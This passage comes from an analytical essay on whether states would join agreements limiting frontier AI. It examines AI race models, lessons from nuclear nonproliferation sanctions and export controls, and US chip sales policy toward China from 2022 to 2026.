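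Denying a state chips could lead it to accept limits by lowering its chance of winning. A state that valued victory at 2 and had a 65 percent chance would expect 2 × 0.9 × 0.65, or 1.17, from racing, and would refuse an agreement worth 1. If losing its chip supply cut that chance to 50 percent, racing would be worth only 0.90 and the state would accept. A state that valued victory at 10 would accept only if denial cut its chance below 11 percent. Denial would have to be nearly crippling, and a state with a good domestic chip industry could probably avoid that.

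Aarne and Petrie apply the same calculation to a state deciding whether to enter the agreement when the starting positions are unequal. They say a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning might still join given plausible values. With the values in their own example, it would not join, because the agreement is worth 1 and racing would be worth 1.08 (1.5 for winning, times a 0.9 chance of avoiding catastrophe, times a 0.8 chance of winning). It would join if the risk of catastrophe were above about 17 percent. They also suggest that the laggard could offer concessions. In this example, a concession that made the agreement 8 percent more valuable to the leader would be enough, but the increase would have to be 44 percent if winning were worth 2.

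The paper also misstates its result. It says that no chance of winning can justify defecting if the risk of catastrophe, P(doom), is greater than 1/U(W), where U(W) is the value of winning. Its condition actually gives a threshold of 1 − 1/U(W), which is the same only when winning is worth 2. When winning is worth 1.5, a 33 percent risk is enough to rule out defection, rather than 67 percent. When it is worth 5, the risk has to reach 80 percent, rather than 20 percent. The error therefore makes agreements look too fragile when the prize is small and much too stable when it is large.

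Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that the model is simplistic. It treats conquest by a rival as no better than extinction, when most states would rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the 74 percent threshold would fall to about 68 percent. The model also allows only complete success or catastrophe, and only full compliance or defection, so it leaves out cases such as a refused inspection. At very high levels of risk, it implies that a state would never defect, however sure it was of winning. Aarne and Petrie call this unrealistic, because a state far ahead could give up some of its lead to make its AI safer. They still think their basic conclusions would hold in a more detailed model.

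### How bad a catastrophe would have to be

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, is more optimistic than Aarne and Petrie, largely because it assumes that a catastrophe would be much worse. In its simplest version, a state that builds superintelligence while its rival pauses wins for certain unless it loses control. Mutual restraint is stable when the chance of losing control is above:

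1 / (1 + how many times worse catastrophe is than winning is good)

Winning and catastrophe are both measured against a mutual pause. If catastrophe is only as bad as winning is good, the risk of catastrophe has to exceed 50 percent for the pause to be the better choice. That threshold falls to 10 percent if catastrophe is nine times as bad, and to 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. The post calls nine times a conservative assumption, since catastrophe would mean a complete loss of human control and probably extinction.

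Aarne and Petrie's main example can be put on the same scale. It values the agreement at 1, winning at 1.5 and catastrophe at 0, so catastrophe is only twice as bad as winning is good. If catastrophe were nine times as bad, winning would be worth about 1.11, and a defector would gain nothing by racing at a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, even if it were certain to win whenever catastrophe was avoided. The two calculations therefore agree when they use the same ratio, but governments have never said what ratio they would use.

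A commenter on the post doubted that catastrophe must be so much worse, because a leader who expected superintelligence to cure aging might see victory as the difference between dying and living almost forever. The commenter also pointed out that losing might not be so terrible if the winner shared many of the loser's values.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes a stronger objection from Leopold Aschenbrenner. He argues that governments that took AI seriously enough to fear its dangers would also see that economic and military dominance was at stake, so their temptation to break out of an agreement would grow along with their fear. This is a serious problem for anyone hoping that better information about AI will produce an agreement, because the information has to raise the perceived danger more than the perceived prize.

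### When a moratorium serves a state's interests

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model a moratorium on superintelligence between a frontrunner and a laggard. Each state can pause or race. Four variables decide what it does:

- The capability gap is how far ahead the frontrunner is.
- The winner's advantage runs from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
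- The cost of losing control is measured against a safe victory worth 1 and can be greater than 1.
- Technological uncertainty determines how reliably greater capability leads to victory.

Racing instead of pausing raises a winning state's chance of causing a catastrophe from zero to 15 percent. It also makes the state faster, so when uncertainty is low, a state that is level with a pausing rival can raise its chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent by racing.

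The model produces four strategic worlds. In "Safe Harmony", losing control would do so much damage that both states pause. In "Preemption", both race because they fear a rival's victory more than a catastrophe. In "Trust", mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable, so the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do. In "Subversion", the frontrunner pauses while the laggard races to overtake it.

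The formulas of Roussel and colleagues give the following thresholds for two states with equal capabilities. Low uncertainty is 0.1 on their scale and moderate uncertainty is 0.2.

| | Cost of losing control at which a mutual pause becomes stable | Cost at which a state pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, moderate uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
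| Winner's advantage of 0.7, low uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the winner-takes-all case with low uncertainty, both states race if the harm from losing control would be less than 1.6 times the value of a safe victory. If the harm would be between 1.6 and 8.9 times that value, they need to trust each other to pause, and if it would be greater, both pause. A smaller winner's advantage makes restraint easier, which fits the joining condition when limits reduce a state's chances of winning. More uncertainty also makes restraint easier, because extra speed is then less likely to bring victory.

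All these numbers depend on the assumed 15 percent risk. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys in which 38 to 51 percent of AI researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. They also cite an older survey that put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31 percent. Those answers are compatible with many other figures. If the risk were 5 percent, the threshold for a stable pause in the winner-takes-all, low-uncertainty case would rise from 1.6 to 2.9, even though the model would also give a racing state a smaller gain in speed.

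A pause in this model is much less demanding than a long halt. When both states pause, the danger disappears, but each has the same chance of eventually winning as when both race. The frontrunner therefore keeps its advantage, which helps explain why it is often the more willing of the two to pause. A cap that let the laggard catch up would hurt the frontrunner far more, so the results do not show that the United States should accept one.

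The laggard's incentives matter more for a policy of denying AI inputs. In the model, the laggard becomes harder to persuade to pause as it falls further behind. With equal capabilities and low uncertainty, it will join a pause if the harm from losing control of AI is at least 1.6 on the model's scale. When its chance of winning has fallen to 12 percent, that threshold rises to about 3.6. Racing while the frontrunner pauses would raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. Racing also adds less risk for a laggard that will probably lose anyway, because only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe in the model.

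Chip controls that stay in place whatever a state does could push it toward this gamble, but controls that end when the state joins hurt it only while it stays out. If racing without chips gave the laggard the same 12 percent chance as pausing, it would gain nothing by racing and would pause. A coalition therefore needs to make its offer of chips believable, or denying them may produce a more reckless rival.

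Other models make this danger look smaller. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard with low capability avoids risky technology unless it catches up with the leader, and the worrying case is a highly adversarial rival close behind the leader. Roussel and colleagues assume that racing multiplies the laggard's odds by the same factor however far behind it is. That assumption seems doubtful for a country that lacks the chips to take advantage of lower safety standards.

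### Why decisive races are more dangerous

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) call a race decisive if a small lead in performance greatly improves a state's chance of winning, regardless of the size of the prize. In their model, each state divides its effort between safety and performance. A state gains little by neglecting safety when the race is hardly decisive, so it tends to be careful. But if the better performer always wins, even the smallest improvement in performance can be worth a large risk.

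Limits also reduce a state's chance of winning by more when the race is more decisive. Suppose safety rules leave one of two otherwise equal rivals slightly behind, by 0.1 on the model's performance scale. With decisiveness at 5, its chance of winning falls from 50 to 38 percent. With decisiveness at 20, it falls from 50 to 12 percent, about three times as large a drop from the same limits. Being denied chips and other AI inputs also does more damage in the more decisive race. Decisiveness therefore increases both the loss from accepting limits and the loss from being denied inputs, and doesn't by itself favour joining or staying out.

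Emery-Xu and colleagues find that when states do not know their rivals' capabilities, risk always increases with decisiveness, unless there is no risk to begin with. When states do know them, risk is higher in a perfectly decisive race than in one where performance hardly matters. Hostility also raises risk, because a state that would suffer badly from its rival's victory accepts more danger to prevent it.

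The leader's caution also depends on the gap between the rivals. In a perfectly decisive race where both know the gap, the leader's safety level equals the gap divided by a measure of hostility, up to a maximum of 1. With hostility at 0.9 and a gap of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of one third, which means a two-thirds chance of disaster if it wins. With a gap of 0.9, it takes no risk. Denying an outsider chips and other AI inputs could therefore make the leader more careful if it kept the outsider far behind. It could make the leader less careful if it only narrowed the outsider's lead or left the two close together.

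Emery-Xu and colleagues use the first atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. Nobody knew how much extra effort would help, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942, the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb would work. Secrecy and spending increased, and the United States tested the bomb even though some of its scientists still worried it might ignite the atmosphere. The example fits the model, but the war would have encouraged secrecy anyway.

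### Two players and guessed payoffs

The models of Abraham, Aarne and Petrie, Roussel, and Emery-Xu all have two players. This reasonably simplifies the American-Chinese rivalry, but a coalition needs to recruit many states and decide what to do about those left out. Roussel and colleagues expect extra players to leave less room for a stable moratorium. A third state could overtake two rivals that had both paused, and the more developers there are, the less any one of them can reduce the risk by stopping.

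The models also mostly assume that every state is already in the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest letting states in the models decide whether to enter, and point out that most countries have never invested in a nuclear weapons program. For most of the states a coalition would recruit, whether to enter is the decision that matters, and the joining condition suggests it would usually be easy. The two-player models are most useful for the few states that would find it hard.

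Nobody has measured the value of winning, the harm from losing or the damage from a catastrophe. These payoffs are assumptions, and modest changes to them can reverse the result. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) also assumes national payoffs to model when states would enter an agreement voluntarily. The calculations are therefore more useful for identifying what a state's choice depends on than for predicting whether China or the United States would join.

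Roussel and colleagues add that the people and groups within a state have different interests. An American president faces an election every four years and may care more about a short-term victory than about the country's long-term interest. A chip company that would gain from exports and an army that wanted better AI would also try to influence the decision.

### Perceived odds and perceived danger

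Roussel and colleagues think governments are growing more afraid of losing control of AI. They cite open letters from researchers, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley Declaration signed by 28 countries, and the creation of government AI safety institutes. In their model, a state that became more worried would find restraint more attractive.

This evidence is fairly weak. Most of it concerns researchers, the public and Western governments, and a government can sign a declaration without intending to give anything up. President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, another of the examples, in January 2025. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* mentions that Xi Jinping has spoken about the risk of losing control, but its author is unsure how to interpret this.

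One government's worry about catastrophe isn't enough to secure an agreement. Suppose two states in Aarne and Petrie's model both value winning at 2, and each thinks it has a 60 percent chance of winning if it races. A state that puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 percent expects a payoff of 0.96 from racing and accepts the agreement. A state that puts the risk at 5 percent expects 1.14 and refuses. Abraham and colleagues leave out this kind of disagreement by assuming that both countries see the benefits and dangers in the same way.

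Overconfidence can also prevent a deal. If winning is worth 2, an agreement is worth 1, and racing carries a 10 percent risk of leaving both states with nothing, two states that correctly put their chances of winning at 50 percent would each expect 0.90 from racing and prefer the agreement. If each put its chances at 60 percent, both would expect 1.08 and refuse, although they could not both be right. An overconfident state might also dismiss the threat of being denied chips because it trusts its own engineers to find a way around the shortage.

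A state can also race because it wrongly thinks it is behind. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated how many long-range missiles they had, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the Soviet leaders hoped to discourage the Americans, who instead built missiles rapidly. When US officials learned in 1961 that their estimates had been wrong, the United States had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

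## What sanctions and nuclear programmes show about states with high stakes

The payoffs in these models are guesses because no government has yet had to choose between frontier AI and a coalition's penalties. Many governments have faced a similar choice about nuclear weapons. Some believed their country's survival could depend on having a bomb, and foreign powers threatened to cut off their trade, technology or military protection if they built one. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their weapons programmes, while Pakistan and North Korea built bombs. These cases are the closest historical test of whether penalties can change the decision of a state with high stakes, though nuclear weapons differ from frontier AI in important ways.

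### Why rivals concede less than friends

In *When do economic sanctions work?*, Ang and Peksen (2007) found that the outcome of sanctions depended heavily on how much the disputed issue mattered to the country imposing them, and on whether it mattered more to that country than to the target. With frontier AI, the issue might matter more to a coalition than to Brazil, which has no frontier developers to protect. It probably wouldn't matter more to the coalition than to China, because both sides would think they were competing for the same thing.

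Peksen (2019) says sanctions achieve major goals, such as weakening a foreign army, less often than modest ones, such as freeing a political prisoner. A government that expected AI to decide wars would see a cap on frontier models as an attempt to weaken its army. Peksen also says sanctions tend to work better against democracies and allies than autocracies and hostile countries.

Allies give way more easily than adversaries because, as Drezner (1999) argues in *The Sanctions Paradox*, governments think about future disputes as well as the present one. A government that expects to clash with the sanctioning country again worries that a concession will strengthen an opponent and invite further demands, while one that expects good relations can treat it as a one-time loss. In 1991, for example, the United States held back $10 billion in loan guarantees from Israel over new housing in the occupied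 territories. Prime Minister Yitzhak Shamir refused to stop building, but his successor, Yitzhak Rabin, agreed to restrict it and got the guarantees. The paradox in Drezner's title is that countries are more willing to sanction adversaries than allies, even though allies often concede and adversaries seldom concede much.

Grieco's formula for relative gains gives a rough version of this argument. Suppose, with invented numbers, that if the target concedes, it loses 20 and the sanctioning country gains 20, while if sanctions continue, each loses 40. A target that cares only about its own payoff concedes, because losing 20 is better than losing 40. A target that minds falling behind as much as its own losses (k = 1 in the formula) resists. For that target, conceding is worth −60, because it loses 20 and falls 40 behind, while resisting is still worth −40, because the sanctions hurt both countries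 equally.

If the sanctioning country loses only 10 from the sanctions, resisting is worth −70 to the same target, so it concedes. Sanctions can therefore make even a rival concede when the country imposing them loses little. Denying chips comes close to meeting this condition while chips are scarce.

Hovi, Huseby and Sprinz (2011) also argue, in *When Do (Imposed) Economic Sanctions Work?*, that sanctions succeed more often when threatened than when imposed. A government that expects to lose more by resisting than by complying has good reason to give in before the sanctions begin. Imposed sanctions work only if the target misjudged something, such as how much they would hurt, and then discovered its mistake.

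### The nuclear programs that never began

The record of nuclear sanctions is hard to interpret. The political scientist Nicholas Miller argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that sanctions have failed since the late 1970s to stop nuclear weapons programs already under way, but that the threat of sanctions has deterred other states from starting them. Studies of only the sanctions that governments imposed miss the states that decided against a program before any were imposed, a problem statisticians call a selection effect.

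The states that end up under sanctions are the ones that were least likely to give in. Suppose 20 governments are considering building a nuclear bomb. Fifteen depend heavily on the United States and drop the idea when it threatens sanctions. The other five depend on it much less and go ahead, and the United States sanctions them without success. Someone who looked only at the sanctions imposed would count five failures out of five, although the threat had deterred 15 of the 20 governments.

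Nearly a dozen countries started nuclear weapons programs between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have started since, according to *Nicholas Miller*, a Brown University profile of the researcher. Miller dates the decline to the late 1970s, when Congress wrote nuclear sanctions into law. This made the threat of sanctions more credible, and the United States began to use them regularly against states seeking a bomb. He also found that countries more dependent on the United States were less likely to seek one.

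In a roundtable held by ISSF, a forum for research on international security, to discuss Miller's later book, Julia MacDonald calls his emphasis on American sanctions "convincing". But the threat of sanctions wasn't the only change. More countries joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and many of the governments that most wanted a bomb had already started programmes by 1980, so those left to deter were probably less interested.

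The link with dependence helps Miller's case, because these other changes also affected countries that didn't rely on Washington. However, it doesn't show which kind of dependence mattered. In his doctoral dissertation, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, Miller describes a threat to withdraw economic and military support together. A coalition that denied chips would withdraw only the economic part, which is probably the less important one.

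### Military protection and money

South Korea and Taiwan had strong reasons to want a bomb. North Korea had invaded the South in 1950, and China, which claims Taiwan, had tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964. In the mid-1970s, South Korea announced that it would buy a French plant for separating plutonium from used reactor fuel. The United States threatened to stop supplying fuel and equipment for a reactor under construction in South Korea, and promised to keep American troops in the country. The purchase did not go ahead. Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, reports a similar outcome in Taiwan in 1975 and 1976.

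The troops matter more to this argument than the reactor, because losing American protection could have left South Korea without the security it wanted the bomb for, while losing fuel would have made electricity more expensive. If its government put the country's chance of surviving at 90 percent with American protection and no bomb, and at 75 percent with a bomb and no protection, then the more it valued survival, the more willing it would have been to give up the bomb. This is the case in the joining condition where a higher stake favours joining.

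Pakistan's choice was different because its officials considered a bomb essential to national survival. India had defeated Pakistan in 1971, in the war that created Bangladesh, and tested a nuclear device in 1974. *Could Anything Be Done to Stop Them?*, a case study from the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center (NPEC), compares Pakistan's position against India with India's position against China, which had already helped push India toward its own bomb. American aid was valuable to Pakistan but had not prevented its defeat. If, for example, a bomb raised Pakistan's chance of survival from 60 to 80 percent and losing the aid barely changed that, no plausible cut in aid would have been enough to dissuade it.

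Washington also didn't press as hard as it could have. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States needed Pakistan's help, and full military aid continued under the Reagan administration and until 1990. By then it was too late to stop the programme. According to a chronology by Koch (2014) in *Explaining the Path and Pace of Nuclear Weapons Programs*, Pakistan was making weapons-grade uranium in 1983 and could drop a bomb from an aircraft by 1989. An assessment published by the Carnegie Endowment concluded that the sanctions from 1990 onward had "no apparent good result". During those years a network led by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold nuclear technology abroad.

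Pakistan is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that high stakes make states resist sanctions. It had a strong motive to build a bomb, but the United States also cared more about Afghanistan than about stopping Pakistan's nuclear programme. A coalition could have the same problem if it needed minerals, military bases or help in a war from a state outside it.

The United States had no alliance or aid program to withdraw from North Korea, whose government expected conflict with Washington whatever it did. North Korea joined the NPT, cheated on it, withdrew and tested a bomb in 2006. Verdier says its program accelerated as Soviet promises of protection became less believable in the late 1980s and after Russia dropped them in 1991. Removing protection can apparently push a state toward a weapon if nobody has offered to continue it in return for restraint. Most theories of international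 relations did not predict North Korea's success, and ISSF notes that Miller and Vipin Narang wrote separately about why.

North Korea may also have doubted that restraint would end the pressure. CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019) says that a threat deters only if the target believes it, expects the penalty to outweigh the value of the weapon, and thinks complying would prevent the penalty. American allies could usually expect good relations to continue if they gave up the bomb, but an enemy that expected sanctions either way would have little reason to comply.

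Verdier's statistics allow a rough comparison between protection and money. He analysed when 157 countries without recognised nuclear weapons ratified the NPT. The table shows the change in the rate at which countries still outside the treaty joined it.

| Characteristic of the country | Change in the rate of joining |
|---|---|
| Long-running rivalry with a neighbor | −41% |
| Defense guarantee from a superpower | +71% |
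| More US aid per person (one standard deviation) | +4% |
| Higher income per person (one standard deviation) | −35% |
| Larger population (one standard deviation) | −23% |

A country with both a defense guarantee and a rivalry joined at roughly the same rate as a country with neither, because the two effects almost exactly offset each other (0.59 × 1.71 ≈ 1). Aid made hardly any difference. Rich and populous countries, which could more easily afford a bomb, joined more slowly.

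The comparison is limited because a state either has a guarantee or does not, while aid varies by degree, and because the superpowers did not hand out guarantees at random. The estimates also depend on treating the Rio Pact, a defense treaty between the United States and Latin American countries, as an exception. Its members were slower to join the NPT, and Verdier has no good explanation for this. Before he made the exception, none of his security measures had a statistically reliable effect. Still, the result fits what happened in South Korea and Pakistan, and it counts against any plan that relies on money alone to win over a state that fears a rival.

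Past failures are also a reason to be less optimistic about tougher measures. Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* reviews American efforts in the 1970s involving South Korea, Pakistan, Iran and West Germany's nuclear trade with Brazil. It concludes that optimism about America's ability to dissuade such countries is misplaced.

### Different terms for different states

If some states need a defense guarantee and others need hardly anything, offering everyone the same terms is wasteful. Verdier models the founders of the NPT as a buyer trying to purchase restraint as cheaply as possible. Each of the other states has one rival. It gains z if it alone gets the bomb, loses z if only its rival does, and pays c to build one. It is willing to join when:

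reward for joining + penalty for staying out ≥ z − c

If a bomb is worth 10 to a state and costs 4 to build, the state will agree not to build one only if the reward for agreeing and the penalty for building total at least 6. A state with a mild rivalry, to which the bomb is worth only 3, would agree without either. If a more intense rivalry made the bomb worth 50, the total would have to be at least 46.

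Now suppose ten states each need 1 to join and an eleventh needs 6. A treaty with equal terms for all would have to give every state 6, or 66 in total. Giving every state 1 and the eleventh another 5 would take only 16, plus a separate negotiation. If a state needs 46 and the founders value its restraint at 40, they do better to leave it out and punish it.

Verdier finds all of these arrangements in the nuclear record. Mexico, Peru, Senegal and Morocco ratified the NPT quickly because they had little use for a bomb and wanted American fuel for research reactors. Sweden was also satisfied with the treaty, though it gave up more. In 1963 its prime minister told the United States that Sweden could build weapons "rather quickly and quite easily", and that its decision would depend on what West Germany did.

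Other states received something extra. The United States had promised its allies nuclear protection, and the Soviet Union had promised the same to most of its European allies. Egypt received American assurances about Israel's nuclear plans. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the nuclear weapons left on their territory by the Soviet breakup after American mediation and financial help. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

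An AI coalition could work similarly. Countries without frontier developers could sign a standard agreement, perhaps in return for chips they want anyway. A Gulf state with large data centers might want a guaranteed supply, while Japan or South Korea might care more about defense. The founders would then have to decide whether including the most reluctant states was worth meeting their demands. The NPT restrained most other countries without Pakistan, but an AI coalition without China or the United States would leave one side of the most important rivalry unrestrained.

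Punishing a state that will never join can still deter others. By Miller's argument, sanctions on Pakistan could fail there and still discourage another government from seeking nuclear weapons. But the coalition has to keep accepting the losses from a sanction that produces no visible result.

Threats also tend to bring in less willing members. Suppose the state in the earlier example, which needs a combined reward and penalty of 6 to join, has an even chance of cheating undetected. If the founders offer a reward of 6 and no penalty for staying out, they need a penalty of 6 for cheating. If they offer a reward of only 2 and threaten outsiders with a penalty of 4, the penalty for cheating has to rise to 10, because a member that joined mainly to escape punishment has less to lose if inspectors catch it. By the same logic, a coalition that recruits by denying chips would have to punish cheating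 more severely than one that recruits by sharing benefits.

The founders also have to stay united. After India's nuclear test in 1974, the main exporters of nuclear technology formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but they soon disagreed, and the group didn't meet for 13 years. The United States, Canada and Australia controlled most of the uranium supply, while France, West Germany, Switzerland and Belgium were willing to sell plants for enriching uranium or separating plutonium.

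Between 1977 and 1991, countries joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty at about half the rate of the years before and after. Argentina and Brazil started weapons programs, South Africa built a bomb, and Libya, Iran, Iraq and North Korea began breaking their promises under the treaty. In the early 1990s the suppliers agreed on stricter controls, and Argentina, Brazil, Chile and South Africa later joined the treaty. Verdier credits the restored cooperation among suppliers for this change, but the Cold War ended at the same time and his statistics can't separate the two effects.

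These are largely the same years in which Miller thinks the American threat began to work. The two findings differ partly because Verdier studies treaty members and Miller studies new weapons programs. Libya, North Korea and Iran after its 1979 revolution also had little American support to lose, which fits Miller's account, but Argentina and Brazil are harder to explain this way. The threat was also less automatic than the law suggests, because the Carter administration exempted India from sanctions and Reagan spared Pakistan. Washington probably deterred governments that depended on it, but more independent governments could turn to exporters who were willing to sell.

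### Whether denying technology stops a program

Export controls are meant to stop even a government that no threat would persuade, by denying it what it needs. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, doubts that they can. He studied 20 countries' histories with the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning machine that separates the uranium needed for a bomb. He concludes that nearly every state can now make the basic design, which dates from the 1960s, without foreign help and without materials that export controls could block.

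Fourteen of those countries acquired centrifuges with "only a minimum of technical and human resources", according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), a report on the study. In an interview with MIT News, *3 Questions*, Kemp says the technical barrier disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s. The remaining difficulty is running a research program well, which Libya and possibly Iraq seem to have failed to do. He recommends focusing on why states want a bomb, including the threats they face and the status they hope to gain.

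States can also get around denial. Once a few poorer countries have learned to make the technology, they can trade it among themselves in "proliferation rings", as Braun and Chyba call them. Braun and Chyba expected a growing number of developing countries to escape the existing controls this way. Khan's network sold complete centrifuges, bomb designs and instructions.

Defenders of export controls usually make a weaker claim than the one Kemp attacks. They accept that controls can't stop a determined state forever, but argue that controls make its program more expensive and give diplomacy more time. Pakistan decided to build a bomb in 1972 and to speed up the work in 1975 and 1977, according to Koch's chronology, but it had no weapons-grade uranium until 1983. Even after it had tested bombs, its program needed foreign spare parts and special materials. A delay like this can be enough if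 the rivalry driving the program fades in the meantime, as it did between Argentina and Brazil.

It is hard to know how much of Pakistan's delay came from export controls. Koch's own statistical analysis links the pace of nuclear programmes mainly to domestic politics. A government was less likely to speed up its programme if civilians had weak control over the armed forces, and more likely to do so if its nuclear agency was independent. Foreign threats had much less influence on the pace, although having a nuclear rival was one of the strongest predictors of starting a programme. High stakes may therefore explain why a state starts a programme, but not how quickly it proceeds.

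Kemp's evidence is compatible with the claim that export controls delay nuclear programmes. His 20 countries show that a state can eventually make centrifuges without help, but not how long it would have taken if it could have bought everything it wanted. The disagreement is over policy. Kemp wants governments to shift their effort toward motives, while the case for export controls depends on the delay being worth the effort.

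Pressure can also strengthen a state's motive to seek nuclear weapons. Petrovics (2018), in *Nuclear (De)Proliferation*, analysed more than 8,000 observations of countries from 1945 to 2012. She found that the most common coercive tactics are more likely to encourage a nuclear programme than to reverse one. A policy's success depends most on what it signals about the target's security, so she recommends reducing the demand for weapons over reducing the capability to build them.

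This can be consistent with Miller, because a threat that deters a friendly government from starting a programme could easily alarm a hostile one that has already started. China is already suspicious of the chip controls. Tightening them might slow its developers but also convince its leaders that they need to win the AI race.

### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Kemp's argument depends on the technology staying the same. In the article that Nextgov quotes, he points out that "the technologies needed to make nuclear weapons have remained static" while countries' industrial skills have grown. Huawei, by contrast, is trying to match AI chips that keep improving. A state that gets the bomb ten years late still has a working weapon, but today's best AI chip will be obsolete if a state needs ten years to build it.

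Delay is therefore a more serious penalty in AI, at least for a state trying to lead, but it is less useful for preventing a particular dangerous capability. As algorithms improve, outsiders will eventually reach that capability with whatever chips they have, much as the countries Kemp studied did with centrifuges. Denying chips would suit a coalition that wanted to keep a rival behind more than one that wanted to prevent everyone from building superintelligence.

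States can also be satisfied with a modest nuclear arsenal. In 1989 Pakistan slowed its program because civilian and military leaders agreed that they could already deter an attack, and possibly because they wanted to reassure Washington. The slowdown lasted for years, but the program sped up again in 2007. Kemp says most of the countries that mastered centrifuges, including Italy and Sweden, stopped short of building weapons and seemed satisfied with having the option.

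A leader in frontier AI that stopped work could lose its lead within months. A state with a few dozen hidden warheads can accept a freeze because it already has the arsenal it needs, but an AI leader has no similar point at which it can stop and keep its advantage. This makes restraint harder to accept for a state that thinks it must lead. If being slightly behind is safe, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest, a state could treat AI more like a small arsenal and settle for models good enough to deter its rivals.

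The civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are also easier to separate than those of AI. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to about 3 to 5 percent, while bombs typically use about 90 percent, so inspectors can measure enrichment levels. The NPT's founders could therefore offer peaceful technology as a reward without giving away weapons. In *Supply to Deny*, Gibbons (2019) finds that these offers persuaded states to join the treaty and did more for nonproliferation than recent research suggests.

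Civilian and military nuclear technology were never completely separate. Koch found that previous experience with reactors was one of the strongest predictors of a decision to seek a bomb. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) is more reassuring, at least in its title. Both can be true, because reactor experience can raise a small risk without making it large. Civilian and military uses are much harder to separate for chips, because the same Nvidia processors can be used to run a hospital's software, train a frontier model or plan a cyberattack. Withholding chips is a harsher penalty than withholding reactor fuel, but supplying them as a reward gives the new member more of what the coalition is trying to limit.

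The largest difference between the nuclear cases and frontier AI is in the protection a state could get in return for accepting limits. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their nuclear weapons programmes while remaining under American nuclear protection. A coalition could make a similar offer to Japan or South Korea by promising to defend them against AI-enabled attacks and giving them access to the best models. Nobody can make that offer to China, because it would want protection against the United States, and no third power could protect the United States from China. The South Korean and Taiwanese cases are therefore encouraging for efforts to recruit middle powers, but they are a poor guide to how China or the United States would respond.

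The NPT required little of its most powerful founders. It let the United States and the Soviet Union keep their weapons in return for a promise to negotiate disarmament, which Verdier says they never delivered. They were able to cooperate because both wanted to keep the bomb from other countries, and each could put pressure on its own allies. This is one reason the treaty, which Belfield uses as a model, fits testing and inspection better than a cap or a halt, which would require the leading states to restrain themselves. Some American defense analysts already oppose such restraint. In July 2026 the National Institute for Public Policy published an article titled "Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake".

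## How states have responded to offers and denials of AI chips

Nobody has offered a state chips in return for limits on frontier AI. But since 2022 the United States has refused China advanced chips, offered it weaker ones, sold large numbers to the Gulf monarchies and formed a group of countries around the AI supply chain, and it has asked for something different each time. The responses give some idea of which concessions governments will and won't make for chips.

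### China discourages its own companies from buying

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The rule covered chips that combined high processing power with fast connections to other chips, so Nvidia sold Chinese customers versions with slower connections. Chinese internet companies ordered billions of dollars' worth. The United States banned sales of those versions to China in October 2023, and Nvidia designed the H20, which has about 15 percent of the H100's processing power but more and faster memory, so it is poor for training models but good for running them.

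In April 2025 the Trump administration required a license to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China, which amounted to a ban, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge. In July the administration decided to allow sales again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said this was part of a trade deal over rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers needed and China had been holding back. Washington therefore exchanged chips for magnets rather than limits on AI. In August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 percent of its revenue from these sales, which worked much like a tax on chip exports.

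Beijing then made the chips harder to buy. On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that the H20 had a "backdoor", a hidden way to track or disable it. Nvidia denied this. Officials asked companies to justify their H20 orders, and in September reportedly told them to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter when the US ban began, but about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October, when sales were legal again. In November, Reuters reported that the government had told state-funded data centers to use only Chinese chips.

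In December 2025, President Trump improved the offer, saying Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power, if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. Under the rule that followed in January 2026, an outside laboratory had to test the chips, China could receive at most half as many chips as American customers, and buyers could not use them for military purposes. The terms did not limit how capable a Chinese company's models could be.

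According to Reuters, Chinese customs officers at first refused to let the H200 in, and officials told companies to buy it only when necessary. Later in January the government reportedly approved several hundred thousand chips for large internet companies, with conditions. But in late February Nvidia said it had earned nothing from the new policy and didn't know whether China would let the chips in. US and Chinese decisions have therefore both contributed to Nvidia being, in its words, "effectively foreclosed" from the Chinese data center market.

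China still wants American technology, though. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that looser chip controls were among President Xi's main requests before he visited Washington in September 2026. China discourages its companies from buying one American chip while asking for permission to buy others, so its reason must be more complicated than indifference.

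### Four explanations for Beijing's refusals

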